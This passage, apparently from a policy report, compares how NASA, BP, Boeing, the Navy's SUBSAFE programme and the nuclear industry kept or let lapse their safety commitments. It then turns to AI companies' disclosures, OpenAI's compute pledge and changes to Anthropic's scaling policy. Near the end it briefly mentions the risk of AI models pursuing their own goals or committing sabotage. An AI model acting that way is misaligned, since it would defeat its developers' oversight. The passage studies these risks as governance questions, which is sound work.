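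Foam from the same place hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing, but managers declined to request them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven of its crew died.

Before the accident, a reader of NASA's internal files could have seen that something was wrong without predicting a hole in the wing. The files showed that two launches would take place before the foam report was due, and that NASA had moved a familiar fault to a less serious category without a technical reason. NASA also kept a list of 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The number and age of waivers are process indicators that fit on one line of an annual report.

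### Warnings without authority

NASA had plenty of overseers. The Board's staff reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on the agency and the shuttle. The longest series came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress established in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. The panel advises both NASA and Congress and reports every year.

The panel's record was mixed. In 1995 it attacked Kraft's claim that the shuttle was mature, saying this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". A year later, it concluded that the streamlining had not created unacceptable risks. In April 2002 its outgoing chairman, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so worried about shuttle safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the panel as independent but often not very influential.

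In March 2000, after two close calls on a single flight, another team of outside and NASA experts warned that the shuttle programme was accepting risks because it had succeeded before, and that cost-cutting was eroding its management of risk. The warning had some effect. NASA had already begun to recognise that its staff cuts had gone too far, and it stopped cutting before it reached its target and announced that it would hire several hundred people. But money for safety upgrades soon shrank again. In its 2002 budget, NASA planned to spend $1.836 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years, and a year later it planned $1.220 billion.

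None of these overseers could delay a flight. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that each launch require three "keys", held by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body. The Board thought this imperfect, but agreed that someone outside the programme needed the power to stop launch preparations.

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver. Programme managers would still manage cost and schedule, but they could no longer exempt themselves from a rule. The model drew on the US Navy's submarine programme and on the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks military satellite launches for the Air Force. The Board reported that 2.9% of launches with these checks failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The Air Force may also have used better-proven rockets,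 so the checks may not explain the whole difference. The Board also told NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress on the reforms. Had NASA been required to do this from 1986, the reports would have revealed much sooner that its safety office was only half independent.

All nine members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned in September 2003, after criticism that it was ineffective. NASA appointed new members, and the panel still reports. Its 2025 report, which NASA (2026) announced on 25 February, lists workforce, acquisition, technical authority, budgets and the growing complexity of human space flight as connected sources of risk. Space and Defense's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report* says the panel acknowledged progress on several major programmes. Still, most of the panel's concerns were already familiar in 2003, and technical authority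 was the Board's main remedy.

The same month, NASA published its findings on the first crewed flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the space station. Several thrusters failed as it approached the station in June 2024. NASA sent the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts, who had expected to be away for little more than a week, spent nine months in space before returning safely. The investigators criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and NASA itself belatedly classed the flight as a mishap of the most serious type. Jared Isaacman, who had become head of the agency two months earlier, said that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to do so. As with the foam, managers with an interest in the programme had chosen how seriously to classify its failures.

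### BP's refineries and its oil wells

BP had a warning in 2000, when its complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three serious incidents in two weeks, none of them fatal. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published the lessons in 2003. One was that companies needed to measure how well they were controlling major hazards, because a low injury rate did not show this. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls, which have different causes from rare events such as explosions.

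On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed into an old disposal drum with an open stack, shot out of the top and exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers that the refinery had placed close to the unit.

In its final report in 2007, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but cannot issue fines, traced the accident partly to decisions made far from the refinery. BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed costs at its refineries in 1999, after merging with Amoco, the previous owner of Texas City. Executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the plant was already in poor condition. Amoco's safety standards had also called for replacing drums like the one in the accident with safer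 equipment, such as a flare to burn off escaping gas, when a unit had major changes. The standards were still in place in 1997, but the refinery replaced the worn-out drum with a new one of the same design.

Managers in Texas City could see the danger. In 2004 the site had one of its lowest injury rates, about a third of the industry average, yet three workers died there in major accidents that year. Consultants who surveyed the staff in January 2005 found an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe. A safety plan from the same month as the explosion listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. BP gave the low injury rate more weight than these warnings, and an outsider would usually have seen only the injury rate.

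Government safety inspectors had missed the problem too. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, then dropped the citation in a settlement. The agency mostly inspected after accidents and rarely did the long, specialised inspections that a refinery needs.

After the explosion, BP paid OSHA a $21.3 million fine and agreed to correct the faults at Texas City. It also commissioned an independent panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. The Baker Panel reported in January 2007 that BP had emphasised personal safety and had not provided effective leadership on process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The panel asked BP's board of directors to appoint an independent monitor for at least five years. BP accepted and chose Duane Wilson, a retired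 refining executive who had served on the panel. Wilson reported to the directors annually on progress at the company's five American refineries.

A regulator can enforce a safety agreement when it goes back to check, as OSHA did with BP. In 2009 its inspectors returned to Texas City, concluded that BP had failed to make many of the promised corrections and proposed $87.4 million in new penalties. BP disputed this, but in 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the uncorrected faults. Like NASA's advisers, the inspectors had a written list of what had been agreed, but they also had a deadline and the power to impose a fine.

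On 20 April 2010, an oil well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, killed 11 people, and the blowout caused an enormous oil spill. The presidential commission that investigated found that work on the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. It identified a series of decisions that saved time and increased risk, made without properly weighing one against the other. On the day of the explosion, executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

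The well was outside Wilson's remit. BP had designed its oversight for refineries after one exploded, although the Baker Panel's main criticisms concerned leadership, resources and what the company measured, which were not specific to refineries. It is unclear whether a wider remit would have helped. Transocean owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and the people in charge made several crucial choices in the last few days, which an annual visitor would not have seen. But in the three years before the accident, an overseer could at least have asked whether BP's drilling division used process indicators. After the spill, BP appointed a second independent expert, for drilling.

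### Boeing and the employees who certify its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, but has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. The law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. From 2009 Boeing chose and managed these employees itself, whereas earlier ones had dealt directly with the FAA. They know the designs well, and new aircraft would take far longer to approve without them, but they are still internal reviewers.

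Competitive pressure shaped the 737 MAX from the start. In 2010 Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. Boeing promised airlines that existing 737 pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The original version could act on the reading of a single sensor, and Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

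A faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Boeing reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and promised a software fix within months. The FAA allowed the fleet to keep flying. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The fix was still unfinished on 10 March 2019, when MCAS contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight that killed 157 people. Boeing had been working on the software, but the company and the FAA were wrong to judge that passengers could safely keep flying until it was ready.

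The House of Representatives' transportation committee published its findings in September 2020. It described cost and schedule pressure throughout the programme, and a countdown clock in a conference room, much like NASA's screensaver. A 2016 Boeing survey was perhaps the clearest warning. Of the employees doing delegated certification work who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing had measured its reviewers' independence two years before the first crash, but the public learned the results only after the second crash.

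Boeing had also broken an earlier promise. In 2015 it paid the FAA $12 million to settle several cases and agreed to improve its compliance over five years. In 2021 the FAA collected another $5.4 million because Boeing had missed some of the agreed targets. Like the penalties in the California law discussed earlier, this was very small for a company of Boeing's size.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading officials about MCAS. In January 2021 it agreed to suspend the prosecution for three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and strengthened its compliance programme. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. In the same period, Boeing created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, and since 2022 it has published an annual safety report under that officer's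 name.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair rivets and closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it. They had not recorded removing the panel. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents, blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers. It found that the company had known for about ten years of problems with the procedure for removing parts, and it criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated violations.

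Boeing's reporting lacked a yearly count, drawn from the company's own audits, of parts removed without a record. That count would have been a process indicator of the fault that opened the door panel. A monitor could have asked for it, but the experience of BP's refinery expert gives some reason to doubt that a monitor appointed over a fraud about pilot manuals would have looked at rivet repairs.

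Congress had meanwhile ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture and its delegated certification. The reviewers did most of their work before the blowout and reported in February 2024, making 53 recommendations. They found a "disconnect" between what senior managers and other employees thought about safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the certification unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against its members, but retaliation was still possible. The FAA later alleged the kind of pressure the reviewers feared. In September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly because, it said, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve a 737 MAX that the member believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

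The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, which followed two fatal crashes. Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor, but a judge rejected the deal, partly over how the parties would choose the monitor. A new agreement in 2025 replaced the guilty plea and the monitor with further payments and an independent consultant, and the court dismissed the charge that November. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with no court-supervised monitor. The FAA has kept more control. It limited 737 MAX production after the blowout and did not raise the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 42 until October 2025. In 2019 it took back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX, and in September 2025 it began to return part of that work to Boeing. These limits cost Boeing money every month they last, so they probably put more pressure on its managers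 than a fine does.

### Why accidents cannot show how often promises lapse

This section covers NASA, BP and Boeing because they had accidents. Their histories can show how a safety commitment weakens, but not how often it happens. Suppose that 100 organisations make a safety promise and 20 let it lapse. Over the next decade, each of those 20 has a 10% chance of a major accident, while each of the other 80 has a 2% chance. On average, there will be 2 accidents in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Someone who studies only the accidents will find a lapsed promise behind more than half of them, although four in five organisations kept theirs, and will miss the 18 lapses that didn't lead to an accident.

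An accident is not firm evidence that a particular promise lapsed. The shuttle made 88 flights from its return to service in 1988 through Columbia's last. If the chance of losing a shuttle had stayed at 1% per flight, the chance of at least one loss in those 88 flights would still have been 59%. The case that NASA's commitment had weakened therefore rests on documents such as the waivers, the postponed foam report and the safety budget, which would be just as worrying if Columbia had landed safely.

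Hindsight also biases the search for evidence. Investigators who know that foam destroyed a shuttle search the files for foam and find warnings. But any large organisation's files contain warnings about many things, most of which never happen, and a manager in 2002 did not know which of several thousand critical items would fail. The clearest individual warnings, such as the prediction of a death in the Texas City plan, are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, unless similar plants without accidents produced no such warnings.

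Some comparisons within the cases are less exposed to these problems. NASA inspected Atlantis for debris damage in 1988, before the cuts and the deadline, but declined to inspect Columbia after a similar event in 2003. OSHA's inspectors returned to Texas City with a list and judged the refinery against it, so their findings did not depend on another explosion. But finding out how far pressure makes lapses likely, and whether the remedies work, also requires studying organisations that faced similar dangers and kept their promises.

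## Commitments that lasted in submarines and nuclear power

At least two American safety commitments have lasted for decades despite coming under pressure from budgets or deadlines. The US Navy has run a programme to stop its submarines from flooding since 1963, and the companies that own nuclear power plants have inspected one another since 1979. Both commitments followed an accident, as the promises of NASA, BP and Boeing did.

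### The loss of the Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine to the surface.

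The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard. The Navy had evidence of a dangerous fault but did not test the remaining joints because of its schedule.

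Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out of submarines and to get them back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Diagrams for each submarine show which parts SUBSAFE covers. A shipyard can more easily refuse to compromise on a limited set of parts than on everything on board.

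Certification depends on records that workers make and sign as they do the job, such as weld forms and test results. Without them the Navy will not certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants the submarine to sail. The same rule applies to repairs, so anyone who opens up a certified part must sign for the work and the tests that follow. Under such a rule, Boeing's missing record of the removed door panel would have been a reason to hold the aircraft back.

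The Navy divides authority among three offices. Programme managers manage cost and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow any exception, and a safety office audits the work. Before a submarine goes to sea for trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. NASA never gave its own safety office that power after Challenger.

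The auditors check individual submarines and the organisations that work on them, including private shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters. Every year staff must attend training about the Thresher. They listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### The Navy's record

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men and did not have a SUBSAFE certificate. No certified submarine sank in the programme's first 50 years, according to Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who once chaired its oversight committee. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, was still using it in April 2022, 59 years after the Thresher sank.

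The comparison with 1915 overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines outside combat, counting the Thresher, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost six or seven more by the time Sullivan testified in 2003. It lost only one. The difference is probably not luck, though newer designs also contributed to it, along with SUBSAFE.

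*Reflections on safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website by a former spacecraft engineer, argues that the Scorpion had no certificate because of schedule pressure and weak commitment to the new programme. Sullivan told Congress that the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have prevented. Both could be right. Either way, the Navy was still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the Thresher sank, and the claim that no certified submarine has been lost does not cover such exceptions.

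SUBSAFE also eroded, as sceptics would expect. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation of the programme, and a year later it made the safety office independent. Audits then found discrepancies, and several safety-critical components failed. A group of senior reviewers, prompted by the loss of Challenger, concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy discovered this through audits, before it lost another submarine. The original programme lacked the independent safety office that outsiders now admire, which the Navy introduced as part of these reforms.

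Money has been a problem too. The command hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 but gained only 300 overall, and government orders to cut staff continued. Sullivan told Congress he was worried about whether the command could keep supervising submarine construction and maintenance properly.

### How nuclear plant owners police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that inspects its members' plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

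*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explained why reactor owners paid for inspections of their competitors. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, including the best-run companies. Owners were also linked financially, because under the Price-Anderson Act they first buy private insurance for their reactors and then jointly insure one another for larger losses. *Preparing for the Improbable*, by Dubin and Rothwell, argued in the 1980s that reactors would be safer if owners paid according to their own risk instead of contributing equally. Equal contributions give a company reason to worry about other companies' plants but do not reward it for improving its own.

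A company that fears an accident at a neighbour's plant can still hope that other owners will do the expensive work, so INPO has to find the weak plants and put pressure on them. It describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 people, some of them on loan from other plants, who watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine everything from maintenance to leadership. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the results to the company's chief executive in person.

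Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the chief executives must also meet with one another to discuss INPO's evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant, but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. INPO also sends its reports to the insurance company that its members own together, and the results affect their premiums. The insurer can therefore see how careful its customers are, which is one of the conditions for insurance to work.

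If a company ignores INPO, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO can't close a plant, but the NRC can. When INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it tells the company to report the violation, and makes sure the NRC hears about it if the company does not. So although INPO is a private organization whose board is mostly executives of its member companies, a company cannot escape supervision by leaving it.

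INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and that far fewer plants receive low scores. These are INPO's own claims, and they do not separate its contribution from that of the NRC or the companies. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, gives the companies' own teams most of the credit. INPO also admits that emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and that the industry is struggling to reach its goal of halving the number of serious events from the 2021 level.

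### When reactors were sold into competitive markets

In INPO's early years, its members barely competed. Each company sold electricity in its own area, at prices that state regulators set to cover its costs. That began to change in the late 1990s, when many states opened their electricity markets and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

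Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. This method removes the effects of nationwide trends, such as better equipment, and of lasting differences between the two groups. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) lists four measures: unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. The sold reactors improved on all four compared with the rest, even though they were producing more electricity. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

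The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research, and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The dispute is about whether competition made reactors safer, and neither side found that it made them more dangerous.

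Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. Malfunctions and the NRC can both shut it down, so an owner who wants to keep selling power has to keep the equipment in good order. In the metal mines discussed earlier, by contrast, higher prices made it more expensive to stop work for safety. Competition may therefore do less harm when unsafe conditions interrupt production.

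Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker safety regulation, or at a plant that is about to close and has no future profits to protect. The study also could not directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. Results may also differ in other countries. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), which examined reliability rather than safety, found that opening electricity markets had very different effects across countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada.

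### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

An owner's wish to keep a reactor running can also work against safety, because some faults are visible only when it is shut down. In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes in its reactor lid, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant, then compromised on a mid-February shutdown.

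In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid leaking from the cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's cooling water, and it had started to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC's inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid without realising what they meant. The agency also considered FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It underestimated the risk of delaying a shutdown, and even its estimate was above the level it normally accepted. The NRC's inspector general blamed the delay largely on concern about what a shutdown would cost the company,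 according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*. The agency's chairman strongly disputed this, and NRC (2004) told the auditors that their draft was unbalanced.

INPO also missed the problem, although its teams regularly inspected American plants while the lid corroded. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a task force called the incident preventable and blamed the nuclear industry, the NRC and the owner for failing to learn from earlier problems. The NRC's own task force made 51 recommendations, and the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that senior managers accepted all but two. But when the auditors reported in 2004, the agency had yet to carry out more than half of its planned changes.

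A good rating can be dangerous if it leads inspectors to look less closely, because they are then less likely to notice that it is wrong. Since 2021, INPO has deliberately taken a similar risk by adjusting its visits between full reviews to each plant's performance, with the smallest team having only four people. This frees inspectors for the plants that seem to need them most.

INPO keeps its ratings confidential because it believes that staff would be less frank if outsiders could read the reports. That concern is reasonable, but confidentiality also prevents the public from checking what INPO's inspectors thought of Davis-Besse before the hole was found. Confidential ratings can pressure a chief executive, but people outside the industry can't use them to judge whether the inspectors are doing their job.

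### What the lasting commitments have in common

The submarine and nuclear programmes are famous because they lasted, so studying them has the same weakness as studying only accidents. The conditions they share may not be why they lasted. But NASA, BP and Boeing lacked several of those conditions, which makes those conditions more plausible as causes.

Both programmes have written standards that inspectors can apply. Such standards are possible even when technology changes, since the Navy revised its submarine requirements 37 times in the first 11 years. But its engineers knew what a sound pipe joint was and could test for one. AI developers have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but no agreed test shows that a model is safe, and a new model may need different tests from the last one.

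In both fields, people who are not responsible for the schedule can stop the work. The technical authority and the safety office have this power in the Navy, and the NRC has it in nuclear power, though Davis-Besse shows that the NRC may hesitate to use it. AI companies mostly lack this safeguard. A company can give a safety team the right to stop a release, but its leaders can usually take that right away.

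Knowledgeable inspectors also keep returning when nothing has gone wrong. AI companies employ enough experts to inspect one another, but an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn to gain a competitive advantage. That promise is easier for companies that all sell the same electricity than for AI companies, which could use a better training method to win their rivals' customers.

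Carelessness costs a reactor owner money fairly quickly, through lost production and higher insurance premiums. But a company can keep earning money from an AI model with a dangerous capability until somebody misuses it, and perhaps afterwards, unless a regulator or insurer steps in.

Neither programme faced a race to release a new product. The Navy has no commercial rivals, and a reactor owner who postpones an inspection gains a few weeks of electricity sales, whereas an AI developer that skips a test may gain a lasting lead. Freedom from such a race is the condition that a fast-moving, competitive industry most clearly lacks. The reactor sales Hausman studied do not show whether safety commitments would last in one, because those companies were competing to run existing plants well.

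AI companies do share one condition with reactor owners, in that each company has a reason to fear an accident at another in its industry. Reactor owners had that reason long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they set up INPO only after it.

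## How AI companies have kept their commitments since 2023

AI companies have had only a few years to keep or break their safety promises, and the evidence is best for promises to disclose information. The public usually learns what a company spent on safety, or why it held back a model, only from the company's own statements, former employees or reporters.

### The White House commitments

The broadest check is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find faults. They answered each question for sixteen companies, including Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers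 scored every answer separately, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of each score reflects what the company would have done anyway.

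Companies did well on commitments that also served their business. All sixteen described what their models can do, which also helps promote them. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies got full points automatically because they made no such models. The other half averaged 84%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the scores it lists for individual companies fit the lower figure. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required public evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

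A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but at least one company publicly answered each question about model weights. The scoring was generous in other respects. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting child sexual exploitation.

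The scores are most reliable for the promise to report publicly on new models, because a company that publishes nothing has broken that promise. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven points for this promise, the ones awarded for reporting a model's limitations and suitable uses. But the study could not test whether companies kept their promises when doing so required a sacrifice. A company that tested its models when it had plenty of time got the same point as one that delayed a launch to test them.

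### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his researchers had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but their account agreed with Leike's. OpenAI published no figures that could have confirmed or refuted it.

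Even with those figures, people could have argued about whether OpenAI had broken its word. The promise set no yearly amounts, so OpenAI could have left most of the team's computing power until the fourth year. The total promised was also only a fifth of what the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, that amount would have been less than 1% of the total by July 2026.

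In the summer of 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the promise differently, writing that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This may be a larger amount, but its purpose is much broader. The original team studied a problem that would matter mainly for future systems, whereas "safety efforts" could include the filters and tests that OpenAI needs to sell its current products. An outsider cannot check whether OpenAI has kept either version of the promise without seeing how it uses its computers.

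### Models released before their safety reports

In 2025 several companies released models before publishing safety documentation for them. OpenAI launched its research tool, deep research, in early February and published the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March and also took about three weeks to publish the model's first safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety documentation six weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

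In the White House commitments, which xAI never signed, OpenAI and Google promised a report on each "significant" new release. The companies decided which releases were significant, so they could argue that a release didn't need a report. Google called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, although the public could use it. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

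Outsiders need the report on a model's tests most in the first weeks after launch, when they are deciding whether to use the model and could still persuade the company to change something. A company that publishes late may still have tested on time, but if the report comes out after the launch, nobody outside can tell whether the results influenced the decision to release.

Anthropic found four lapses when it reviewed the first year of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still lists them on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the text. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the required safety margin.

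The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. In three of the four cases, though, it responded partly by changing the policy. For example, after missing a testing deadline by three days, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That explanation is reasonable, but the company still relaxed a requirement it had failed to meet.

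By 2026 the largest companies were doing better at disclosure than at most other safety work. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-. These were each company's highest grades across the index's six areas. California's law had also begun to require a report with each new release.

The most important gap is now before release, when companies use new models internally for weeks or months, often to write code and run experiments. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing fitted in with this internal use, and it said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A report published on launch day, as promised, can therefore still be too late for some of the risk it describes.

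### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. The policy defined rising levels of dangerous capability and included a pause commitment. The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm ..." safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

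Anthropic's commitment to pause was never absolute. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version already contained an exception. It originally applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to cover any rival that was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who believed it had bound itself to pause.

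In 2025 Anthropic made two smaller changes. In March it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May it decided that the security standard it now uses did not have to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely than an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but the company relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

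Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stronger ones planned for future models, including protection against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a model only in limited circumstances that depend on its competitors. In exchange, it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

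Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters because most of the time nobody knows what competitors are doing, and that uncertainty now favours the weaker safeguards instead of the stricter ones.

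The timing also attracted suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the old policy, if a model had that ability, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the obligation. Opus 4.6 was probably not the cause, since work on the new policy had begun a year earlier. But Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because its models were getting closer to the thresholds.

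### The case for dropping the promise

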